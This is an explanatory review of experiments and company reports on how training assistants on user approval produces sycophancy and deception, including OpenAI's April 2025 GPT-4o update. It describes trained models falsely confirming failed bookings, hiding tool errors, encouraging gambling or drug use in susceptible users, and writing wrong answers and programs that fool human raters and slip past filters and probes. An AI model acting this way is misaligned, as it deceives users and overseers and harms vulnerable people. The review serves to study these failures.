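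Political conversations seem to follow a similar pattern. Naveed and Fain cite experiments by Rathje and colleagues (2025) as showing that people trust and prefer sycophantic chatbots, and that discussing politics with one makes their views more extreme and more certain. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that standard models did not change attitudes in those experiments, but models made explicitly sycophantic or anti-sycophantic sometimes did.

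Agreement and flattery can also affect users differently. Conlon and Schwardmann cite Sun and Wang (2026), who studied attitudes toward self-driving cars and found that agreement without flattery increased trust. An assistant that adopts the user's view without praising them may therefore be trusted more than one that does both, and its bias is probably harder to notice.

### Whether users notice

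People can recognize sycophancy when a questionnaire asks about it. In an experiment for *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.3 standard deviations higher for sycophancy than less sycophantic ones. They noticed differences in uncritical agreement and fawning much more than differences in excitement.

Many people don't notice sycophancy unless they are prompted to look for it. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) describes an experiment in which 24 novices used chatbots to solve technical problems. Half of them noticed no difference between the sycophantic chatbot and the other one. Another five noticed a difference but attributed it to formatting, tone or the depth of the explanations. One participant rated a chatbot's reliability as low because it had blamed their problem on overfitting, meaning a model had learned its training data too closely to handle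 new cases, and the participant still didn't believe that diagnosis. The paper presents this as under-reliance, or trusting the chatbot too little.

Some users notice sycophancy and object to it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined how people discuss ChatGPT's sycophancy and found serious concerns in about 9.5% of the discussions, particularly that constant validation could support harmful thoughts and bad decisions. One user, however, credited validation with improving someone's mental health. People who join such discussions have already noticed the behaviour, so the figure is weak evidence about users in general.

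### Ratings from real conversations

The best evidence from everyday use comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with Claude. The researchers looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, for example by confirming a conspiracy theory or by writing a message to an ex-partner that the user sends unchanged. Severe cases were rare. The most common type risked distorting beliefs, usually through sycophantic validation, and occurred in about one in 1,300 conversations.

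The researchers then examined conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds of distortion got a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. But according to Anthropic, ratings fell below the baseline when there were signs that the user had acted on a distorted value judgement or taken an action that didn't reflect their values. Some users who sent messages Claude had drafted wrote that they immediately regretted it.

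Users who adopted false beliefs and seemed to act on them were the exception, and kept rating the conversations favourably. This is perhaps because someone who sends the wrong message can get an angry reply within minutes, while someone who confronts an imagined conspirator may take a denial as further proof of the conspiracy.

These comparisons are observational. Few users click the buttons, and Anthropic says that those who do may be unusual and probably rate very good and very bad conversations more often than others. Hearts on Meta's assistant clustered in emotional conversations, and if thumbs-up on Claude do the same, risky personal conversations would score well partly because of their topic. An automated classifier judged the risk from the transcript alone, so some of the beliefs it flagged may have been true.

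### When agreement wins and when it loses

The preference for agreement is strongest when an answer judges the person rating it. Cheng and colleagues found it in disputes about people's own behaviour, and the largest margin in Chatbot Arena was for invalid moral and interpersonal claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report that it is also stronger when users show little openness to disagreement, though these may be the users who most need correction.

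Agreement matters less when people want help finding a right answer. Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment were more eager to consult a chatbot about tasks that were complex or had a correct solution, and less eager to consult it about moral ones. Many people still bring personal problems to assistants, so a company's approval data will depend partly on the mix of questions its users ask.

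High stakes do not reliably make people prefer accuracy. The margin in favour of agreeable answers was smaller for high-stakes claims than for low-stakes ones in HH-RLHF (2.9 points versus 12.5), but larger in Chatbot Arena (16.3 versus 7.8). In Community Alignment it was close to zero for both. HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena may differ because crowdworkers grow more careful when they imagine a serious problem, while users who actually have one want reassurance. Nobody has tested this by giving both groups the same answers.

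People can prefer accuracy to agreement when flattery replaces useful information, or when acting on an answer soon reveals that it was bad. A user who wrongly believes that antibiotics cured their cold sees no sign of the mistake, so they would probably still favour the false answer if they rated it a week later.

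## What happens to honesty when models are trained on approval in experiments?

People often reward agreement, though not always. Several research groups have trained models on approval and compared the models' answers before and after. Most used a language model to simulate the users, because collecting thousands of real ratings for every round of training would be slow and expensive. Their experiments show what models can learn from approval, but only to the extent that simulated users behave like real ones.

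Training an assistant on approval could make it dishonest in several ways. Suppose a user asks it to book a cheap flight to New York and wrongly believes the ticket is refundable. The assistant could agree with the error by confirming that the ticket is refundable. It could overstate its confidence by promising that the plane has wi-fi without having checked. It could omit bad news by praising the fare without mentioning a nine-hour stopover. Or it could falsely report its work by saying that it booked the flight when the booking failed. The evidence is stronger for some of these behaviors than for others.

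### A booking that failed

Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already been through safety training. Another copy played most of the users and rated replies from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as a thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as a thumbs-down, then trained the model on these labels with a version of KTO, the method for unpaired feedback described earlier. They repeated this until ratings stopped rising. They ran the experiment separately for making bookings, advising on risky choices, discussing personal struggles and discussing politics.

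In the booking setting, a user says where and when they want to fly and supplies any missing details. The assistant sends a request to a booking tool, which returns an error. The user sees only what the assistant writes next, not the request or the error.

The simulated users tended to give low ratings when the assistant mentioned an error, and the model learned three ways to avoid mentioning one. Sometimes it told the user that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it discouraged the user from travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. Sometimes it asked for more information, as though it had never tried to book.

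All three replies hide the failure, but only the claim of success also reports work that wasn't done. When the researchers had the model write out its reasoning before each reply, it typically stopped inventing bookings but still did not mention the error.

The experiment left the model few honest ways to please the user. The tool always failed, and its error message included an instruction not to suggest a booking after an error. That made it harder for the model to offer another flight, as a human travel agent might. The result shows that a model can learn to lie about its work when lying earns better ratings. It does not show how often real users would create that incentive.

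### When raters see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang et al., 2024), which Williams and colleagues cite, examines what happens when people judge an AI system but see only part of what it does, a condition called partial observability. A rating can depend only on what the rater sees, so a real booking and an invented one earn the same rating if the assistant describes them in the same words.

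It might seem that users could protect themselves by being sceptical. Suppose, with invented figures, that they value a real booking at 9, an admitted failure at 3 and a false confirmation at 0. If they know that a share s of confirmations are false, but not which ones, the fair rating for any confirmation is

rating of a confirmation = 9 × (1 − s)

Until two-thirds of confirmations are false, users rate a confirmation above the 3 they give for admitting failure. A model whose booking has just failed therefore gets a higher rating by lying, even from users who know exactly how often it lies. Their scepticism also lowers the rating of every honest confirmation.

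Every confirmation in the experiment was false, so users who knew this would have given each one the lowest rating. The simulated users could not find out, because each conversation ended before they would have reached the airport. Real travellers would find out eventually, which is one reason some researchers propose asking for ratings later.

### Agreement with the users who reward it

In the setting the researchers call therapy-talk, users describe an urge to gamble, steal, drink or lash out, and reward the assistant for supporting it. In one conversation, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards is thinking of selling medicine from work. The trained model called the plan clever and advised keeping an eye on the inventory so nobody would notice. In the political setting, the model already agreed with users often before training, and afterwards it endorsed even extreme views. In both settings,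 the model agreed inappropriately, though with plans and opinions rather than factual errors.

At first, all the simulated users in the therapy conversations rewarded encouragement. That is unrealistic, since many people with an addiction would rather hear a difficult truth. The researchers therefore gave the model notes describing some users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and others as independent, and made only the first group reward encouragement.

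Even when just 2% of users were gullible, the model learned to encourage them and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Treating the two groups differently earned the highest average rating, because treating everyone the same way would have lost the approval of one group or the other.

The model could pick out susceptible users even when the notes didn't mention gullibility. In another version, half the users were susceptible, and the only sign of this was their favourite colour. The model learned to encourage users who liked red but not those who liked blue. When the opening messages gave no clue, it had to work out from the conversation whom to encourage and often guessed wrong, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with the others.

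Such targeting is hard to catch by sampling. If an assistant misbehaves in 2% of conversations, someone who reads 100 conversations at random will see two bad ones on average and has a 13% chance of seeing none.

### Tests and filters that missed the problem

Williams and colleagues also gave their trained models two standard sycophancy tests from Sharma, Tong and colleagues. In one, the model answers quiz questions that include the user's guess. In the other, it gives feedback on a poem, argument or mathematical solution that the user claims to like, dislike or have written. Training often made no difference to the scores, even when all the simulated users had rewarded harmful replies. The model trained with 2% gullible users scored no differently from the original model.

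One likely reason is that the test questions contain no sign of a susceptible user, so they do not trigger the behaviour. The result also suggests that a model can learn to encourage gambling without becoming more likely to agree with a wrong quiz answer. Dishonesty did sometimes spread between settings. A model trained only on advice about risky choices, for example, also lied about bookings.

The researchers tried two ways of preventing the harm. They first mixed existing safety data, including the HH-RLHF comparisons, into each round of training. Even when this made up 75% of the training data, it did little to reduce harmful behaviour in therapy-talk. But it improved the models' scores on the standard tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the problem was under control.

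The researchers then had another model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions they tried worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. The filter missed much of this, even though it was shown the tool's error and its instructions gave hiding errors as an example of deception.

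The filter failed for different reasons in different settings. In bookings and risky choices, it often missed subtle steering. In therapy-talk and politics, it removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the model could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. Users kept rewarding the same things, so training still favoured whatever pleased them and got past the filter.

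### How realistic the simulated users were

No real users took part in these experiments. Williams and colleagues explain that repeatedly deploying such models to real people would be very costly and could be unethical. They argue that the simulation needs to be realistic for only a small minority of users, since 2% of users was enough. The ratings of real Claude conversations described earlier give this argument some support.

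But the simulation also made approval much easier to learn from. Simulated users rated every reply on a ten-point scale, whereas users of Meta's assistant give a heart to only about one message in a thousand. If 2% of users were susceptible and gave hearts at that rate, their hearts would appear on about one message in 50,000. A product that handles hundreds of millions of messages a day would still collect thousands of these hearts daily, but they would be mixed with far more from everyone else.

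The setting about risky choices is the least realistic. In it, simulated users who took up smoking or gambling had a good experience and then rated the assistant's later messages more highly. The researchers acknowledge that this setup is artificial.

The same training also made Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, more harmful, so the results do not depend on one particular model. All of these models date from 2024 and are far less capable than today's leading assistants. More capable models might find subtler ways to please users, or more honest ones.

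### Wrong answers that convinced human raters

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) had real people judge the finished models. In a reading task, a version of Llama 2 chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In a programming task, another small model wrote programs to solve assigned problems.

The researchers trained the models on stand-ins for human approval. For the reading task, they used a reward model trained either on people's judgements of similar arguments or on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study found that people usually check programs with a few simple tests.

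Then 35 experienced readers and 10 engineering or computing students judged whether answers from the original and trained models were correct. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, and earned more for judging correctly.

| Task and training reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
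| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely improved. The judges put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them and writing slightly more tests. But the trained model's faulty programs were harder to read and could pass the judges' tests. In the reading task, the original model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended up defending the other. The trained model argued more consistently and invented more convincing evidence.

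A later critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026), found serious flaws in the reading task. The code cut the passages so short that in about 86 to 88% of cases, the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not see the passage at all. Training therefore could not teach the model to find the right answer, but it could still make wrong answers more persuasive. When the critics reran the original version, the trained models gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

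Chandna and colleagues then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts. They gave the whole passage to both the model and the reward model, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

The critics did not repeat the human judgements or rerun the other two versions. The original paper's first author told them that the reward model lacked the passage because human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole story either. The critics reply that those judges had other information to help them. The programming task had milder flaws. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, and a strict length limit may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs.

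The critique does not dispute that training on user feedback can encourage deception. Carroll, who co-wrote it, also co-led the experiments by Williams and colleagues. But it limits what the reading task can show. Approval training produced persuasive wrong answers when neither the model nor the reward had the information needed to establish the truth, but the same kind of training made the model more accurate when both had it.

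### Confident claims about missing facts

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tested whether approval training makes an assistant less likely to admit that it does not know something. They used small Llama models that an earlier project had trained for immediate user satisfaction. In the test, the assistant helps a customer choose among three products. It has information about their features, but the customer can see only the prices.

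For the cheapest product, the researchers varied what the assistant knew about the feature the customer wanted, such as whether a phone supports 5G. They told the assistant that the product had the feature, told it that the product lacked the feature, or did not tell it either way. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B.

| Assistant's information | Claimed the feature, before training | Claimed the feature, after | Expressed uncertainty, before | Expressed uncertainty, after |
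|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% | 8.8% | 1.0% |
| Does not say | 20.9% | 84.5% | 62.3% | 9.7% |
| Lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% | 26.3% | 6.3% |

The middle row is the clearest experimental evidence that approval training can make a model overstate its confidence. If the assistant has no information about whether the phone supports 5G, telling the customer that it does is dishonest even if the claim turns out to be true. Plainly false claims, shown in the bottom row, were also much more common after training.

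Training also increased paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. For example, an assistant might mention an investment fund's strong past returns but not its high risks. Liang and colleagues estimated how much each of four kinds of misleading language worsened customers' decisions. Before training, paltering did about as much harm as unsupported claims. After training, the harm from paltering nearly doubled, and it was the most harmful of the four.

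Paltering became 57.8% more common in the shopping scenarios, but only about 7.9% more common in a broader set of 2,400 scenarios. These counts are less certain than the figures on product features, because an AI judge labelled the replies, and people who labelled a sample agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict.

The comparison doesn't include a version of the model trained equally hard on a different reward, so some of the change could come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from approval. The researchers also chose the cheapest product because customers would be happiest to hear that it had the feature they wanted, so honesty reduced approval more than it usually would. Even so, before this training, the original model, an ordinary small one, said that it did not know in most cases where it didn't.

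### Competing for an audience

Competition puts a different kind of pressure on a model, because businesses often want customers to prefer their message to a rival's. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, to write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. A model wrote two messages about the same product, candidate or news story, and 20 simulated people chose between them. The researchers then trained the model to imitate the message most of them preferred. In another version, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message.

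The models were instructed to remain truthful, but in most cases false claims became more common after training. For example, one pitch written after training described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. The audience compared the pitches without seeing the description, so an invented feature could win votes undetected.

The absolute rates were low, even where the relative increases were large. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose by 188.6%, from 1.66% of posts to 4.79%. False claims in its sales pitches rose from 0.91% to at most 1.43%, or about five more pitches in every 1,000. Disinformation in Llama's social media posts fell from 7.78% to as low as 5.53%.

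The results also depended on how El and Zou simulated the audience. They first gave the simulated people biographies, then repeated the experiment with only details such as age, education and income. With the second audience, false product claims still increased on average, but disinformation in election statements did not. This may be because exaggerated marketing appeals to many kinds of people, while political falsehoods work better when they match someone's outlook.

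Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions, choosing them over the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons. This suggests that the simulated customers were reasonably realistic about what sells. But the participants said only which description made them more likely to buy, so the test does not show whether they were drawn to the false claims or to better writing. Training a model to imitate the better of two messages applies fairly weak optimization pressure, and stronger training might have larger effects.

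### Warmth without approval

Approval could also reduce accuracy indirectly. If users reward warmth, and training a model to be warm makes it less accurate, then ratings could encourage errors even when nobody prefers a false answer. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether training for warmth reduces accuracy, without using approval. They rewrote answers from real conversations in a warmer style while trying to keep the content the same, then trained five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten answers.

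The warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often than the originals on questions about trivia, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The gap was 11 points when users stated a mistaken belief, and 11.9 points when they expressed sadness. In one example, a user says they are feeling down and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the belief, whereas the warm model sympathises and agrees.

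Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on cold, direct versions of the same conversations. These models did about as well as the original models or better, which suggests that warmth, rather than extra training, caused the errors. But the warm rewrites may have taught more than a friendly tone, because the researchers counted validating language as part of warmth. A model that learns to validate people's feelings might easily start validating their beliefs too.

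It is also unclear how strongly training on approval would push a model towards warmth, since the evidence described earlier is mixed on whether people reward a warm tone. The warmth experiment provides stronger evidence than the approval experiments that models agree with factual errors, but it cannot show that training on approval would have produced the same warmth.

### What the trained models still knew

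A model that makes more false claims after training may have become worse at judging what is true. Or it may judge as well as before but rely less on that judgement when it answers. Liang and colleagues tried to distinguish these by asking their models multiple-choice questions and recording the probability that each model gave to a statement being true. They treated this as the model's internal belief and compared it with what the model told users:

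Bullshit Index = 1 − |correlation between internal belief and explicit claim|

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined bullshit as speech that is indifferent to the truth. The index is near 0 when a model's claims closely follow its beliefs and near 1 when they are unrelated to its beliefs. A model that always said the opposite of what it believed would also score near 0, because a liar has to keep track of the truth. The sign of the correlation between claims and beliefs distinguishes a liar from an honest speaker.

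Approval training raised the index by 0.285. The researchers conclude that the models mainly became less committed to reporting the truth, rather than confused about it. The increase is the best evidence in these experiments that training changed what models said more than it changed their internal estimates. The evidence is still indirect, because models also produce the multiple-choice answers, and training could affect those too.

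The failed booking is simpler to interpret because the error message was in the text the model had just received. The original model generally told users about the error, but after training it stopped doing so.

The evidence from the other experiments is less clear. Four of the five warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, so they had probably lost little knowledge. But Ibrahim and colleagues did not measure the models' internal estimates, and the warm models also made more mistakes on trivia questions where the user expressed no belief.

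Wen and colleagues looked for signs of dishonesty inside their programming model with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The same kind of probe had almost perfectly detected flawed programs from a model that other researchers deliberately trained to write them. On the model trained for approval, it did little better than chance. Perhaps nothing in that model's internal activity represented its programs as wrong, or perhaps something did and the probe measured the wrong signal.

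Williams and colleagues had one of their therapy-talk models explain its reasoning before replying. It almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, even when it was encouraging someone to take methamphetamine. When the researchers asked the model directly whether recommending drug use was ever excusable, it said no. A model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reaches an answer, so neither the reasoning nor the direct answer establishes what the model believed. But a developer who tested the model only by asking for its views would have found nothing wrong.

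## What happened when companies trained live products on user feedback?

Most of the experiments so far used simulated users. OpenAI, Meta and Cursor have trained live products on the reactions of real users, and each has published an account of the results. None of these accounts directly measures whether feedback made the model less honest. Meta's experiment is the best controlled, but OpenAI's update to GPT-4o is better known and had larger consequences.

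### How OpenAI used votes before 2025

OpenAI made GPT-4o the default model in ChatGPT in May 2024. The Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) describes a shift inside the company toward user feedback rather than evaluations by professionals. ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on their choices. People involved in the training told the reporters that staff called this method LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization".

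Early versions that OpenAI trained heavily on these choices improved little on its internal tests of science and reasoning. But one that the company entered anonymously in LM Arena, the public voting site behind the Chatbot Arena data discussed earlier, did far better than expected. Engineers kept using the votes in later updates, although some staff had warned that relying on them too much could make the model unsafe.

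The gap between votes and test scores isn't proof of flattery, because people may vote for a clearer or more relevant answer that does no better on a science test. In August 2024, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* announced a version of GPT-4o that users tended to prefer. The company said it couldn't yet explain exactly how the answers differed, because measuring such differences in detail was still a research problem.

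### The update of April 2025

OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong with the April update. The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025).

Engineers made many candidate versions of GPT-4o, each trained slightly differently. They were trying to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data, and one change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. They tested the few candidates that scored highest for intelligence and safety on some users in A/B tests. A version known internally as HH stood out. Four employees told the Times that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

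Before each release, experienced staff at OpenAI also talk with the model, a step the company calls a "vibe check". A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team had found that the HH model felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly.

The sources differ on how clear this warning was. According to three employees, the Model Behavior team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Both could be true if the team discussed the problem informally but didn't report it as a test result.

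OpenAI had no formal test for sycophancy in its release process, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI did test for hallucination (confidently stating invented facts) and deception, but it used those results mostly to track progress rather than to block a launch. Its other tests of behaviour generally gave good results, and the company had to weigh these and the approval of users in the A/B tests against the impressions of a few experts. It released HH because users had liked it, and later called this "the wrong call".

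The ChatGPT update began rolling out on 24 April 2025 and reached everyone the next day. The release notes described the model as more proactive and "better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes". Users soon complained about unearned flattery. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential".

By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI had decided the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night, it tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

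The complaints don't necessarily mean that most users disliked HH. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that the most vocal users hated it, and those users may differ from those in the A/B test. People may also enjoy flattery in one answer but tire of it after a few days. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, similarly says the company focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully consider how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

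### What OpenAI established about the cause

OpenAI states plainly that it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, tested the model, heard the testers' doubts and released the update anyway. It is much less certain about why the model became sycophantic.

OpenAI's second account, published on 2 May, gives an "early assessment" that each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but several may have increased sycophancy when combined. The company believes the combined changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It adds that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, so it "likely" amplified the shift. OpenAI had also seen memory of past conversations make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

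Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite, reporting that OpenAI's teams examined what went into HH and found that the cause was giving too much weight to exchanges users had liked. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on sycophancy collects partial explanations that two OpenAI employees gave at the time. Joanne Jang, who led Model Behavior, said that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used the feedback. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer, said that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects.

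The best test would be to retrain the update without the thumbs-based reward and compare the two models. OpenAI doesn't report such a comparison in either of its accounts. The theory of reward gaps and the experiments with simulated users make the company's explanation plausible, but OpenAI's evidence doesn't show how much of the flattery came from that reward.

The version that OpenAI restored, which staff called GG, dated from late March and was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering and annoying. OpenAI still returned to GG because an older version would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. If the thumbs-based reward first appeared in HH, it cannot explain GG's sycophancy, though the earlier training on side-by-side votes might.

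HH alone cannot account for the mental health crises people had while talking to ChatGPT, because it was fully available for only a few days and such conversations continued through the spring and summer. The Times found nearly 50 of these cases, in which nine people were hospitalized and three died. Some of the conversations involved plain falsehoods, as when ChatGPT told a corporate recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a mathematical formula that would break the internet. OpenAI and others say it is not yet clear how far chatbots cause these crises.

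### What OpenAI promised to change

The two accounts contain overlapping lists of promises, most of which respond to a particular failure in April:

| What went wrong | What OpenAI said it would do |
|---|---|
| Training gave too much weight to short-term feedback | Revise how it collects and uses feedback, with heavy weight on long-term satisfaction |
| Training and instructions did not prevent flattery | Refine both to steer the model away from sycophancy, and add safeguards for honesty |
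| No release test covered sycophancy | Add sycophancy tests to the release process |
| Good scores outweighed the testers' doubts | Let problems such as deception, hallucination or personality block a launch, even when A/B tests look good |
| A/B tests missed the problem | Improve the tests, and sometimes let volunteers try a model first |
| OpenAI did not announce the update in advance and described it too briefly | Announce even subtle changes and explain known limitations |
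| One default personality had to suit 500 million weekly users | Offer a choice of personalities and more control over the model's behaviour |

The promise to let behaviour problems block a launch is the most direct response to what happened. Under it, the experts' impressions could have stopped HH without anyone first turning them into a score.

The promise about long-term satisfaction is harder to assess because OpenAI did not say how it would measure satisfaction. HH had already made users more likely to return, so counting return visits would not have exposed its sycophancy. Letting users choose a personality could also undermine the promise to reduce sycophancy if many choose one that agrees with them.

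### A less agreeable model

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the model's safety tests, explains that the company scored responses for sycophancy and used the scores in training to reward the model for avoiding it. Earlier training on user feedback may have strengthened sycophancy.

On a fixed set of messages that could provoke sycophancy, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's standard model scored 0.052, where lower is better. In a random sample of answers from early A/B tests, OpenAI found that sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users. The GPT-5 system card does not say whether OpenAI scored these answers the same way it scored answers in training. If it did, GPT-5 may partly have learned to satisfy the scorer. The sample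 from live conversations is still more convincing than the fixed test, because it covers what users asked in practice.

The share of answers with at least one major factual error was also 44% lower for GPT-5 than for GPT-4o. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 separately to avoid errors, so this doesn't show that reducing sycophancy made the model more accurate.

Many users objected to GPT-5's colder tone, and within days Altman agreed to bring GPT-4o back for paying customers. In an online Q&A with Altman, one user said GPT-5 had "killed off" a friend. Complaints like this are about warmth and attachment rather than accuracy, so they don't show that users wanted false answers. But they gave OpenAI a commercial reason to make its next models more like GPT-4o.

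### Pressure to win users back

OpenAI updated GPT-5 again in October 2025, after working with more than 170 mental health experts. It reported that answers to people in distress fell short of its standards 65 to 80% less often. That same month, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Turley told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

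Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reported that Altman sent staff another memo on 1 December, calling for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT. Schechner and colleagues at The Wall Street Journal obtained more of the memo, in which Altman wrote that the main way to improve the model was "better use of user signals" and that OpenAI should be at the top of rankings such as LM Arena. One person who had worked on GPT-4o told the reporters that training on such signals had produced a "wow" increase in daily users.

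In *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*, Tangermann took the memo to mean that OpenAI would pursue engagement even if this led to more sycophancy. The published quotations don't establish this. OpenAI told the Journal that it had adjusted its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence, and that it balances this feedback with expert review and extensive testing. Altman reportedly believed that the company had dealt with the worst effects of the method.

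Targeting LM Arena is a better reason for concern. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that its voters favoured agreement most strongly when a moral or interpersonal claim needed correcting. A company that trains a model to win those votes needs some other reward to keep the model from learning to endorse such claims.

OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that feedback from people who liked its warmth had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, estimates that 0.1% is about 100,000 people, which assumes 100 million daily users. The Times gives the number as hundreds of millions, so the true figure may be several times higher. Only paying customers could select GPT-4o,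 so the percentage also understates its popularity among those who had a choice. Business customers could use it in their customised assistants until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

### What OpenAI has reported since

OpenAI still adjusts its models' style in response to users. In the March 2026 release notes for GPT-5.3 Instant, a version built for quick replies, the company wrote that the model "directly reflects user feedback" on tone, relevance and conversational flow. One listed improvement was fewer unnecessary caveats. This could make answers clearer, but a user who dislikes caveats may also dislike necessary ones, and OpenAI didn't explain in the notes how it told them apart. Two weeks later, the company reduced "teaser-style phrasing" such as "You'll never believe…", so it does sometimes remove habits that might increase use by inviting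 users to keep chatting.

A later copy of OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, which runs to August 2026, doesn't mention sycophancy by name in any entry after the reversal of April 2025. The 2026 entries on Instant models list improvements but no known limitations in the models' behavior, despite the promise to explain them. In the last entry, dated 18 August, OpenAI says it has clarified in its Model Spec how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. A user's belief that antibiotics cured a cold is one example of such a premise. Tests are still needed to show whether models follow this guidance.

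OpenAI has also become more explicit about the limits of its tests. On 9 September it revised the alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers whether the model behaves as intended. In the revision, OpenAI warns that finding no failures in the tests does not show that the model is reliable in other settings. OpenAI had made the mistake of treating HH as reliable because it passed every formal test the company gave it.

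### Hearts on Meta's assistant

OpenAI changed several things at once in April 2025, whereas Han and colleagues trained three versions of Meta's assistant that differed only in the weight on a reward model that predicts whether a user will react with a heart. They then randomly assigned users to a version, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Measure | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
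|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers in safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Wrongly refused requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Training on approval clearly increased approval, but the increase looks smaller in absolute terms because hearts are so rare. At the highest weight, users gave about 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. The result for the lower weight is imprecise, with a margin of error from about a 1% increase to a 19% increase.

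In the paper's table, helpfulness fell by 16% at the highest weight, as scored by a reward model trained on the choices of expert raters. This doesn't really support the claim in the paper's summary that the training maintained helpfulness and safety. Han and colleagues consider such a trade-off unavoidable when the total amount of optimization is fixed, and prefer the lower weight.

Most visibly, answers became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, though they didn't get longer. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship.

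The model also learned to say goodbye too often. Users often give a heart as they leave, so messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart. At the highest weight, the model sometimes said goodbye in reply after reply when a user typed gibberish. In one sample, the model answered a greeting by saying that it had been nice chatting. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

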